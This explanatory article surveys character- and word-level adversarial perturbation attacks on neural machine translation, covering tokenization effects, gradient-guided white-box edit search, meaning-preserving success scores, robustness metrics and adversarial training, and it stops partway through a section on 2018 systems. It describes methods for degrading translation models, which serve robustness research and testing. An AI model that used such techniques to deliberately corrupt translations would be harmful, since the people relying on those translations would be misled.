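# Character and Word Perturbation Attacks on Neural Machine Translation

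## How translation models read text and where small edits do damage

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network, either one built only for translation or a large language model (LLM) prompted to translate. Researchers test these systems by making small changes, called perturbations, to the source text and measuring how much worse the translation gets. A perturbation may be a mistyped letter, two letters in the wrong order, a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one, or a near-synonym substituted for a word. Some perturbations happen by accident, while an attacker chooses others because they damage the translation. People can read most perturbed text without much trouble. The subject drew wide attention after Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that misspellings severely degraded the output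 of the best systems of the time.

Why one letter can matter so much has to do with how text gets into the network in the first place.

### Two kinds of translator

The older design has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word j of the source sentence into a list of numbers, h_j, that describes the word and its context. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. To choose output word i, it combines the word it has just written, its own running state, and a weighted sum of the encoder's lists, c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where the weight α_ij is the model's estimate of how far output word i corresponds to source word j. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used the early, recurrent form of this design. The transformer, which nearly all current systems use, at first had the same two parts. A local error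 can spread through both. Every h_j depends on the rest of the sentence, so a damaged word also changes the encoder's output for its neighbours, and a wrong output word becomes part of the input for the next one.

An LLM usually has no separate encoder. It is a decoder that continues a text containing the source. For one such model, Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, used a prompt that asks for a translation from one named language to another, gives the source, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon, after which the model writes the translation. Using an LLM is now the normal way to build a translator. Most of the 36 entries to the 2025 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, used LLMs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine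 Translation Shared Task*. Newer entries add steps around the model. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, have an LLM write a pool of candidate translations, each prompted as a refinement, and then have LLM judges compare the candidates in pairs and vote. These systems still start from the same source text, including any typos in it.

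### Words, subwords and bytes

For both kinds of network, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each token a number. The number selects a row in a table of vectors, and the network receives only these vectors, not the letters. The numbering is arbitrary, so at this stage it makes no difference whether two strings look alike.

Early NMT systems used whole words as tokens, with a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Any other word became an "unknown" symbol, which designers handled by looking the word up in a dictionary or copying it into the output. This approach often fails even on correctly spelled text. The German compound *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant), for example, joins three ordinary words, and no vocabulary can include every such compound.

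Sennrich and colleagues split words into pieces, or subwords, with a method called byte pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until it has made the number of merges the designer chose. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces. The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the merges in the order they were learned.

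Their toy example has four training words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first four merges join *r* to the end marker, *l* to *o*, *lo* to *w*, and *e* to the *r* that carries the marker. The word *lower*, which is not one of the training words, is then split into *low* + *er*. Swapping its last two letters gives *lowre*. The piece *low* still forms, but *r* is no longer next to the end marker, so the two merges that built *er* don't apply, leaving *r*, *e* and the end marker as separate tokens. The swap turns two tokens into four, and the network has to translate the word from those pieces.

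The third option is to read characters, or the bytes that computers use to store them. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic letter. A byte has only 256 possible values, so nothing is ever out of vocabulary. However, the network must process several times as many tokens for the same sentence. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes leading LLMs as relying almost exclusively on subwords, and byte models as consistently less efficient to train. That gap may be closing. According to *Bolmo* (2025), the latest designs, which group bytes into larger patches inside the network, match subword models for the same amount of training computation.

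Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" turns "The doctor arrived late" into "The doctro arrived late". The subword and byte splits below come from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of tokenizers.

| What the model reads | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | doctor | unknown word |
| Subwords (GPT-4o's tokenizer) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Subwords (Llama 3.2's tokenizer) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
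| Bytes (the ByT5 model) | d o c t o r | d o c t r o |

A word model loses the word "doctor" and has to infer from context who was late. A subword model gets fragments whose vectors it learned mostly from other words, and it can recover the meaning only if it learned in training to combine such fragments. A byte model gets the same six letters with the last two swapped. The other three words keep their tokens in every case, because most tokenizers split at spaces first.

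A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, even in the byte model, which looks safest here. Belinkov and Bisk point out that the character models of their time learned to detect particular runs of letters, and a swap breaks every run that includes a swapped letter. A mistyped key is worse in one respect, because it introduces a letter that was not in the word.

Not every misspelling is split into smaller tokens. A tokenizer trained on raw web text may have a single token for *teh* because the misspelling is so common there. Other misspellings produce another real word, as when *week* becomes *weak* or the German *nacht* (night) becomes *nackt* (naked). The tokens are then ordinary but the sentence has a different meaning, so a system that translates *nackt* as "nude" is translating its input correctly.

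Tokenizers can also split words at arbitrary points. The Turkish *saatteki*, "in the hour", contains the noun *saat*, "hour". The tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual LLM, splits the correct form into *sa* + *atte* + *ki* but the misspelling *saatdeki* into *saat* + *de* + *ki*, so only the misspelling keeps the noun whole. Tokenizers also differ in how they handle invisible characters. Some strip or normalise a zero-width space before the network receives the text, while ByT5 encodes it as three extra bytes.

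### Levels of perturbation

Researchers sort perturbations by the size of the unit they change. The same sentence will do for an example of each.

| Level | Perturbed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The doctro arrived late. | two letters swapped |
| Subword | The doctor arrival late. | the piece *ed* exchanged for *al* |
| Word | The physician arrived late. | a synonym put in |
| Inflection | The doctor arrive late. | wrong verb ending |
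| Phrase | The doctor did not come on time. | a paraphrase |

Character edits also include dropping a letter, doubling one, hitting a neighbouring key, or using a look-alike from another alphabet. They usually produce unfamiliar tokens but leave the message clear to a reader. Synonyms and paraphrases keep every token familiar, but they may change the meaning enough to require a different translation. Subword edits are the least natural of the five in the table, since people don't think in tokenizer pieces, but they suit an attacker who works directly with the model's vocabulary.

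### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's translation system mistook one word for another. He had posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer at a building site in a West Bank settlement, with an Arabic caption wishing people good morning. Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to the Haaretz story reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released him a few hours later. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest, as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*.

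Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, attribute the error to the system mistaking the word for another that differs by one letter, in a language that packs a lot of grammar into each word. That is plausible but not established. Commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log, under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), identified the consonants of the word in the photograph as y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m, roughly "may He make them spend the morning". Replacing *ṣ* with *dh* gives "he will slaughter them", and dropping the *ḥ* gives a word that can mean "hurt". But one commenter pointed out that the system need not have confused any letters, because a dictionary lists "to attack by morning" as an obscure sense of the verb the man used. Under all of these explanations, he had written ordinary colloquial Arabic without a typing mistake,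 so the case is evidence of how close a harmless word can be to a dangerous one, and only indirect evidence about typos.

### Putting a number on the damage

To measure what a perturbation does, researchers score the translations of the clean and the perturbed source and compare. Three scores recur.

BLEU compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It computes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, p₁ to p₄, and combines them as BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼, where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. If the reference is "The doctor arrived late this morning" and the system writes "physician" for "doctor", the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is about 54 out of 100. The score is the same if the system writes "driver". BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and no extra penalty for dangerous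 mistakes. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, "attack them" is a far worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle", but BLEU gives both zero because neither shares a word with the reference.

chrF does the same kind of counting with sequences of characters. It takes precision P (how much of the output is in the reference) and recall R (how much of the reference is in the output) and combines them as (1+β²)PR / (β²P+R), where a larger β gives recall more weight; Sennrich and colleagues used β = 3. A system that writes "doctors" for "doctor" now gets most of the credit, which is fairer to languages with many word endings. "Physician" still gets next to nothing, and a lost "not" costs only a few characters.

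COMET is a neural network trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation. It takes the source, the output and the reference, and it can recognise a paraphrase. In perturbation tests, though, if the source it receives contains the typos, a lower score might reflect their effect on COMET rather than a worse translation. Peters and Martins therefore always gave COMET the clean source. COMET's scale also differs from BLEU's. The four systems they tested all scored between 84 and 90 on clean text, so a few points on COMET can separate a weak system from a strong one.

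Systems can also learn to score well on a learned metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that automatic metrics may favour systems that generate many candidates and use a quality estimator to pick among them. Kocmi and colleagues later found that the system that came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair placed considerably lower in the human evaluation. COMET also has its own tokenizer, and the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) includes a paper by Salvin and Hingmire on the bias between scripts that this tokenizer causes in scoring Indian languages.

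### What the attacker can get at

Finding the most damaging edit requires a search, and how an attacker searches depends on their access to the model. "The doctor arrived late" has 20 letters, so replacing one letter with another gives 500 different sentences, before counting swaps, deletions or second edits.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would grow if a given letter changed. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank all 500 replacements approximately. A black-box attacker, such as a user of a commercial translation service, sees at most the model's outputs and has to submit the altered sentences one by one or guess. Anyone with the hardware to run a model with public weights, such as Meta's multilingual translator NLLB, can mount a white-box attack on it. An attacker can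 also build an edit on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

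## What separates a noisy input from an adversarial one

The same misspelling, such as *doctro* for *doctor*, can be a typo or a deliberate attack. How the edit was produced determines what a test score means. Tests with random typos measure how much quality a system loses on ordinary careless typing, while tests with edits found by search measure how much it can lose. If an edit changes the meaning of the sentence, a changed translation may not be a mistake.

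### Average loss and worst loss

Let x be a source sentence, y its reference, M the model and x̂ a perturbed version of x. Let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1 for how bad the translation M(x̂) is, judged against y. Noise is a random draw from a distribution of errors P(x), which gives every way of misspelling x a probability. Robustness to noise is the average loss:

L_avg = E_(x,y) [ E_{x̂ ~ P(x)} ℓ(M(x̂), y) ]

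An adversarial example is the worst input within a set of allowed changes A(x), for instance all sentences one typo away from x. Robustness to it is the maximum loss:

L_max = E_(x,y) [ max_{x̂ ∈ A(x)} ℓ(M(x̂), y) ]

The outer expectation E averages over the test sentences, and a lower loss means a more robust model. Both definitions come from research on image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used the average for corruptions such as fog and blur, and reserved the word "adversarial" for small worst-case distortions tailored to one classifier.

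Suppose a sentence has 50 possible single typos, all equally likely, and one of them ruins the translation while the other 49 do nothing. The average loss is 2%, but the worst-case loss is 100%. A translation service that receives a million sentences like this, each with one random typo, ruins about 20,000 of them, whereas an attacker who knows the bad typo can ruin them all. A tester who draws typos at random needs 35 tries to have an even chance of finding it.

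The average loss depends on P(x), and real typos are not equally likely. If people make the one ruinous typo 30% of the time, the average loss rises to 30% while the maximum stays the same. The maximum depends only on A(x), so allowing more edits can raise it but never lower it.

*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual criticisms that the worst case gives too much weight to very rare events and the average too little to small regions of high loss. It proposes an intermediate measure, (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q), which equals the average when q is 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. In the 50-typo case, this measure is 2% for q = 1, 14% for q = 2 and 68% for q = 10.

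Because an average can't exceed a maximum, a model with a small worst-case loss over A(x) also has a small average loss for any noise drawn from that set. The reverse doesn't hold, as an experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues shows. They trained a French–English model on text with random letter edits. It scored 34.48 BLEU on clean text and 32.62 on new random edits, but only 13.60 when they used the model's gradients to choose the edits. A second model, trained on edits chosen that way, scored 32.72 on random edits and 31.94 on chosen ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) likewise reports that improving adversarial robustness on images also improved robustness to corruption.

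In practice nobody computes the maximum for long sentences. Even "The doctor arrived late" has 118,750 versions with two letters replaced. A published worst case is the worst input a search found, so the true maximum may be higher.

### When a changed translation is a mistake

For images, researchers can define A(x) with a numerical limit on how far the pixels may move, so that people don't notice the change. For text, Michel, Li and colleagues point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) that there is no standard distance between sentences, and that a reader generally notices even one changed letter. Counting edited words doesn't work either, because one substitution can change the meaning. In their example, "he's very adversarial" becomes "he's very friendly", and a system that translates the second sentence correctly gets a terrible score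 against the reference for the first.

So they define the allowed set by meaning. An adversarial perturbation must preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. The argument behind this has three premises:

1. Given two source sentences with the same meaning, a good model produces two translations with the same meaning.
2. The perturbed sentence means the same as the original.
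3. The model's translations of the two sentences differ greatly in meaning.

It follows that at least one of the translations is wrong. This conclusion depends on the second premise, that x̂ means the same as x, because two sentences with different meanings ought to get different translations. Scoring usually relies on the same premise implicitly, since researchers almost always score the new translation against the old reference, which is a correct answer for x̂ only if x̂ still means what x meant.

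Michel and colleagues argued in 2019 that earlier attacks on translators had mostly ignored this question, which greatly affects the results. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks that aim to put a chosen word into a translation or remove one from it. They ran the attacks on 1,418 English–Chinese test pairs and used a bilingual dictionary to check whether each "successful" attack had simply added the word's equivalent to the source sentence or deleted it. If an attack removes "working" from the English sentence, a correct translation should also lose the Chinese word for it.

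| Attack | Goal | Reported success | Invalid successes | Success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | put a word in | 59% | 44% | 33% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | remove a word | 54% | 64% | 19% |
| TextFooler with gradients | remove a word | 85% | 61% | 33% |
| Targeted Flips | remove a word | 46% | 68% | 15% |

The last column multiplies the reported success by the share of valid cases. Random replacement uses no knowledge of the model, yet more than half of its attempts were counted as successes, mostly because they damaged the source word itself. The true rates may be even lower than the adjusted ones, since a dictionary check on one word misses other changes of meaning. Wu and colleagues address this by letting the attacker edit only the other words in the sentence, which is one of several ways to make word replacement a fair test.

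### The success score

Michel and colleagues turned their criterion into numbers. Let y_M be the model's translation of the clean source and ŷ_M its translation of the perturbed one, and let s_tgt measure the similarity of a translation to the reference. The relative score decrease is

d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or 0 if the score did not fall. A sentence that drops from 60 to 45 has a d_tgt of 0.25. Dividing by the clean score makes results comparable between an easy language pair such as French–English and a harder one such as Czech–English, where every score starts lower. A second similarity, s_src(x, x̂), measures how much of the source survived. They recommend reporting both numbers and, where a single figure is necessary, the success score

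S = s_src + d_tgt

S is above 1 exactly when d_tgt > 1 − s_src, meaning the attack destroyed more of the translation than of the source. Leaving the sentence unchanged gives s_src = 1 and d_tgt = 0, so S = 1. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence gives roughly s_src = 0 and d_tgt = 1, so S is again about 1. A successful attack must score higher than both. The same formula works for attacks that target a chosen word if the two similarities account for whether that word is present, although Ebrahimi and colleagues use their own success rate for removing a word.

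For the experiment, Michel and colleagues trained translators from French, German and Czech into English on the IWSLT 2016 data, a collection of translated TED talks with between 114,000 and 220,000 training pairs per language. They used two architectures, an LSTM (a recurrent network of the older kind) and a transformer, and built each with a vocabulary of whole words and again with subwords. The attack was white-box. It made three substitutions in each sentence, using gradients to estimate which replacement would most increase the chance of a wrong next word in the translation. They ran it under three constraints:

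- Unconstrained: any token in the vocabulary may replace any other.
- Nearest neighbours: the replacement must be one of the ten tokens whose vectors are closest to the original's.
- Letter swaps: the replacement must be the same word with inner letters swapped, and the result must not be in the vocabulary. If no swap works, the attack repeats the last letter.

These scores are for the French–English subword transformer, with chrF as the similarity measure on both sides. The second column shows how each constraint changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") in the paper's examples.

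| Constraint | "Pourquoi" becomes | d_tgt | s_src | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | construisant ("building") | 0.253 | 0.727 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | interrogez ("interrogate") | 0.186 | 0.765 | 0.95 |
| Letter swaps | Puorquoi | 0.179 | 0.880 | 1.06 |

Measured only by damage to the translation, the unconstrained attack looks the strongest by a wide margin. When the score also counts damage to the source, only letter swaps consistently exceed 1, scoring between 1.03 and 1.10 across all twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. Nearest neighbours never reach 1, and the unconstrained attack does so only once, with 1.005 on the French–English subword LSTM.

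These are small margins, and d_tgt has two flaws that matter at this scale. It ignores increases in score, so if a harmless edit moves half the sentences from 60 to 54 and the other half from 60 to 66, the average d_tgt is 0.05 even though the average score hasn't changed. It can also miss real damage. One of the paper's examples of an unsuccessful attack misspells two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969". The translation changes from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month, but d_tgt is 0, presumably because the reference begins "This is from July".

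### What chrF can and cannot show about the source

Michel and colleagues based their choice of chrF for s_src on human ratings. They asked people to rate 900 pairs of original and perturbed French sentences, divided equally among the three constraints and among one, two and three substitutions. The scale runs from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) through 4 (essentially equal, but some expressions are unnatural) to 5 (equal and well formed). Two raters judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Raters did the same for 1,200 pairs of English translations and references. The table shows how well each automatic score correlates with these ratings. METEOR is a word-matching score that also gives credit for shared stems and, where synonym data is available, for synonyms.

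| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF is the best of the three, significantly so for French. But 0.586 is a moderate correlation, and it hides a weak spot. Within the letter-swap pairs alone the figure is 0.383, against about 0.6 for the other two constraints. So chrF tracks human judgement worst on exactly the attack that it ranks first.

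A sentence short enough to score by hand illustrates the reason. The chrF scores below compare each altered sentence with "The doctor is not here", using the paper's settings (runs of one to six characters, with extra weight on recall).

| Altered sentence | Meaning | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| The docotr is not here | same | 71 |
| The physician is not here | same | 46 |
| The doctor is now here | opposite | 77 |

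The sentence with the opposite meaning gets the highest chrF score. A high chrF means that few characters changed. This is a good sign when an attack can only swap characters within a word, because such swaps rarely produce another word, but chrF doesn't measure which characters matter to the meaning. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs with a human rating of 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. Most faithful edits therefore score high, but it doesn't follow that most high-scoring edits are faithful.

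Changing the metric can change the conclusion. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea to English–Russian translators. They subtracted the similarity between the two translations from the similarity between the clean and altered sources, so a large positive gap means that a small change in the input caused a large one in the output. Under chrF, random letter edits had a gap of 0.25 and a gradient attack on tokens 0.13, which makes the cruder method look best. Under BERTScore, which compares sentences using vectors from a language model, both gaps were −0.01. In most of their settings the output changed about as much as the input, and they conclude that the models mostly translated the damaged sentences faithfully. One of their random attacks turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon"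 into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", which a person can decode with some effort. It's hard to say how much of its meaning survives, and chrF and BERTScore are bound to score it differently.

Similarity scores from language models can't safely replace human raters either. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, accepts an altered text if its vector is close enough to the original's, but lists as a limitation that this can overestimate how much meaning survives in very short texts. Apparently the vectors don't reliably reflect even a single "not" in a short sentence, where one would expect it to be easiest to detect because it makes up a larger share of the text.

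### Training on edits that keep the meaning

Meaning preservation also matters when a perturbed sentence goes back into training. In adversarial training, the developer generates x̂ during training and teaches the model to translate it as y. If x̂ no longer means y, this teaches the model a mistranslation. Michel and colleagues tested the effect on their word-based LSTM with the loss

L′ = (1 − α) · NLL(x, y) + α · NLL(x̂, y)

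where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the ordinary training loss and α sets the weight of the perturbed sentences. With α = 1 the model trained on perturbed sentences only.

| French–English model | chrF on clean text | d_tgt under letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 55.67 | 0.236 |
| Unconstrained edits, α = 1 | 53.39 | 0.257 |
| Letter swaps, α = 1 | 55.60 | 0.157 |
| Unconstrained edits, α = 0.5 | 55.55 | 0.249 |
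| Letter swaps, α = 0.5 | 55.88 | 0.161 |

Training only on unconstrained edits lowered the score on clean text by about two points and left the model slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. Training on swaps had almost no effect on that score and reduced the damage from swaps by a third. The results for German and Czech were similar.

The clean-text column fits the idea that mismatched pairs do harm. The other column is weaker evidence because its test used the same kind of edit as the better training set, and models usually improve on whatever noise they trained on. A word-based model also turns every swapped word into the same "unknown" symbol, so it was mostly learning to translate sentences with gaps, which is useful but narrower than learning to read misspelled words.

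### Robustness and consistency

S is designed for attacks. For random noise, where the tester sets the error rate in advance and keeps it low, a simpler pair of measures is common. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, start from a problem with reporting BLEU on noisy text alone. Suppose model 1 scores 40 on clean text and 38 on noisy text, and model 2 scores 37 on both. Model 1 is the better choice for translating noisy text, but model 2 is less sensitive to noise. Their first measure separates the two:

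ROBUST = TQ(noisy translation, reference) / TQ(clean translation, reference)

TQ is any score of translation quality, such as BLEU. Model 1 gets 0.95 and model 2 gets 1. Whenever the score falls, ROBUST equals 1 − d_tgt, so it is Michel and colleagues' target-side measure without the check on the source. The omission is reasonable at low noise levels, and Niu and colleagues note that no one should expect a model to recover from extreme perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich had drawn the same distinction for images. Newer classifiers made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but their loss of accuracy relative to clean pictures had hardly improved.

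The second measure, CONSIS, compares the clean and noisy translations with each other, so it needs no reference. It is the harmonic mean of BLEU computed in both directions. Perfect consistency guarantees perfect robustness, because identical translations have identical quality. A model can also be robust without being perfectly consistent, since it may switch between two equally good translations. Consistency doesn't guarantee quality, because a model that produces the same wrong sentence both times is perfectly consistent.

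To try out the measures, Niu and colleagues misspelled each word with a probability of 0.1 and compared three ways of cutting text into subwords. Ordinary BPE always cuts a word in the same place. The other two, BPE-dropout and SentencePiece, vary the cuts at random in the training data so that the model learns to deal with unusual pieces. For English–German:

| Segmentation | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelled | ROBUST | CONSIS |
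|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 39.70 | 29.38 | 74.0% | 60.6 |
| SentencePiece | 39.85 | 31.87 | 80.0% | 66.4 |
| BPE-dropout | 39.65 | 33.13 | 83.6% | 70.7 |

The three models are practically tied on clean text, so a standard benchmark would not have distinguished them. The two new measures nearly always ranked models the same way, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 within each language pair. This supports using consistency as a substitute for robustness when there are no references, at least for models that share the architecture tested.

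Later studies kept the two ideas and changed the details. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) subtracts scores instead of dividing them, replaces BLEU with the learned metric BLEURT, and adds real grammatical errors to the misspellings. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) tests quality and consistency separately on small changes to the source that preserve its meaning, because consistent output matters when another program uses the translation. More recent evaluations tend to use the slope of COMET as noise increases, or the change in an estimated quality score.

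### Hard cases

A typo can be noise without being an adversarial example, as when the German *nacht* ("night") is typed as *nackt* ("naked"). Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude such edits by requiring that the altered word be outside the model's vocabulary. That rule is right for adversarial examples but wrong for measuring noise, because people make these mistakes. The German errors that Belinkov and Bisk collected from human writing include *zieht* ("pulls") for *sieht* ("sees") and *Diene* ("serve") for *Deine* ("your"). *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022) calls these real-word errors, the standard term, as opposed to non-word errors like *doctro*.

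"The meaning of the source" can refer to what the writer intended or to what the text literally says. Noise tests use the first, since the reference translates the sentence the writer meant to type. Context often makes the intended meaning clear. Anyone who reads *gute Nackt* at the end of a letter will understand "good night", so a system that writes "good naked" has made a mistake, even though the vocabulary rule would have excluded the example. When *sieht* and *zieht* are swapped, the sentence may contain no clue to the intended word. The only sound way to decide is to show people the whole altered sentence, as Michel and colleagues did for a sample, because a vocabulary check can't take context into account.

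Synonyms preserve meaning to varying degrees. "The physician arrived late" and "The doctor arrived late" call for the same German sentence in most contexts, but "The medic arrived late" may not. On the six-point scale, a rater might give it a 3, the score for sentences that share the key information but differ in the details. A translator that renders "medic" faithfully then loses points against the old reference. A lower s_src is supposed to compensate for this in S, but the chrF figures above show that s_src can fall far too much for a perfect synonym and far too little for a reversal. Without human ratings, an S of 0.95 or 1.05 for a word-replacement attack is therefore weak evidence.

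Some papers describe random noise as an attack. Belinkov and Bisk introduce their typos and human errors as adversarial examples, Ebrahimi and colleagues call random edits a "black-box adversary", and Burnyshev and colleagues speak of a "synthetic attack". By the formulas above, these are all average-case tests, because nobody chose the edits for the damage they do. The term "black-box" is also confusing, because a black-box attacker can still search by trying many versions and keeping the most damaging one. In the 50-typo example, ten random tries find the ruinous typo 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single try. The result of a "random attack" therefore depends on whether the tester kept the first draw or the worst of several.

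Dialect spelling fits neither definition well. *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing* (Al Sharou, Li and Specia, 2021) separates harmful noise, which is unwanted and serves no purpose, from useful noise, which carries meaning or intention. Regional spellings (*centre* and *center*), several Latin spellings of one Arabic name, and contractions such as *wanna* and *whatcha* all depart from some standard, but the writer chose them and would not want to correct them. Al Sharou and colleagues compare this with speech recognition, where engineers count background traffic as noise and an accent as a variation in speech.

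Under that view a dialect sentence, such as the Palestinian worker's "good morning" post, is a clean source in another variety of the language, and P(x) should not include it as an error. A system that translates the standard spelling well and the dialect spelling badly is still at fault by Michel and colleagues' argument, provided that the two versions mean the same. But a developer who treats dialect as noise is likely to convert it to standard spelling before translation, which loses the tone that a good translator would try to keep. The original reference translation may also be unsuitable, since a casual sentence may deserve a more casual translation than the formal version does.

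The newest work under the adversarial label drops the second premise. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems do badly on them. The reward compares estimated translation quality before and after the rewrite, using a model that scores each translation against its own source without a reference translation. Because the translation of a rewritten sentence is scored against that sentence, a bad translation is a real error even if the rewrite changed the original meaning. On the WMT25 texts, rewriting lowered average COMET from 0.63 to 0.48 and grammatical errors from 3.45 to 1.36 per text. Human raters confirmed the drop in translation quality for a target language not used in training.

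This is a clean way to build a harder test set, but it doesn't measure robustness as either formula defines it. A rewritten sentence is a different sentence, so its score is little evidence of how easily the translation of the original breaks. The rewriting model is rewarded for staying close to the original, but the reward is the same for any similarity above 0.70, and Zogaj and colleagues note that faithfulness was not an explicit objective. They had tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model made only minimal edits and its training collapsed earlier into repeating a few phrases.

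## Typing errors, scrambled letters and real misspellings

Testers can get noisy text by writing a program that damages the words of a clean text, or by collecting mistakes that people have made. Using a program takes little work, is possible in any alphabet and lets testers choose the number of errors. Collecting real mistakes takes longer and is possible for only a few languages. Belinkov and Bisk did both, and their results depend heavily on how many words they changed.

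### The artificial errors

The last column counts the different strings that each rule can produce from "doctor".

| Operation | Rule | "doctor" becomes | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | two neighbouring letters trade places, but the first and last letters stay put | docotr | 3 |
| Scrambled middle | every letter except the first and last moves at random | dtocor | 11 |
| Full scramble | every letter moves at random | otcrdo | 359 |
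| Neighbouring key | the key to the left or right replaces one letter | doctpr | 12 |
| Deletion | one letter disappears | docor | 6 |
| Insertion | one extra letter appears | docxtor | 176 |
| Doubling | one letter appears twice | docttor | 6 |

Belinkov and Bisk used the first four. They applied the swap and the scrambled middle only to words of at least four letters, and the full scramble and the key error to every word. The scrambled middle imitates a popular internet text, written in scrambled words, according to which people can read any word whose first and last letters are in place. This idea has some support, since scrambling slowed readers by only 11% in one reading experiment that they cite.

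Studies implement perturbations differently, even when they use the same name for them. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) went through each word from left to right and swapped each letter with the next one with a probability of 5%, so a letter could move several places. They also replaced letters with random characters, which turned "receipt" into strings like "receipv".

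Deletions and insertions pose a difficulty that swaps and wrong keys don't, because they change the word's length and shift the letters that follow by one place. Fully scrambling a word is far more destructive than any of these. A ten-letter word with no repeated letters has more than 3.6 million orderings, and a reader may not be able to recover the original, so a bad translation of scrambled text is weak evidence of a fault in the translator.

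### The systems of 2018

Belinkov and Bisk tested three architectures on transcripts of TED talks, translating from French, German and Czech into English. They trained one themselves, charCNN, which runs filters over the letters of each word and builds one vector per word. Its German training set had about 210,000 sentence pairs from the same kind of talks. For the other two, char2char and Nematus, they used models that other researchers had already trained. Char2char reads and writes single characters, and Nematus reads subwords. These are the BLEU scores for German.

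| System | Clean | Swap | Neighbouring key | Full scramble | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

One swap per word lowered charCNN's score by almost three quarters and Nematus's by nine tenths. Scrambling all the middle letters made little further difference. On French, charCNN fell from 42.54 to 10.52 with swaps and to 9.71 with scrambled middles. On Czech, all three systems did slightly better with scrambled middles than with single swaps. Apparently one swap was enough to make a word unrecognizable to the model.

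The three systems in the table had different training data, which could explain some of the apparent fragility of subwords compared with characters. Heigold and colleagues avoided this problem by training a subword model and a character model on the same German–English data from the 2016 WMT competition. With a 5% chance of a swap at each letter, the subword model fell from 31.6 to 19.8 BLEU, a loss of 37%, and the character model fell from 30.7 to 25.0, a loss of 19%. Scrambling the middle letters of words reduced the scores to 3.6 and 5.4, so reading characters helped with light damage but very little with heavy damage.

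Commercial translation had the same weakness. Belinkov and Bisk put the text with natural errors through Google Translate, then translated it again after accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker for every mistake it flagged.

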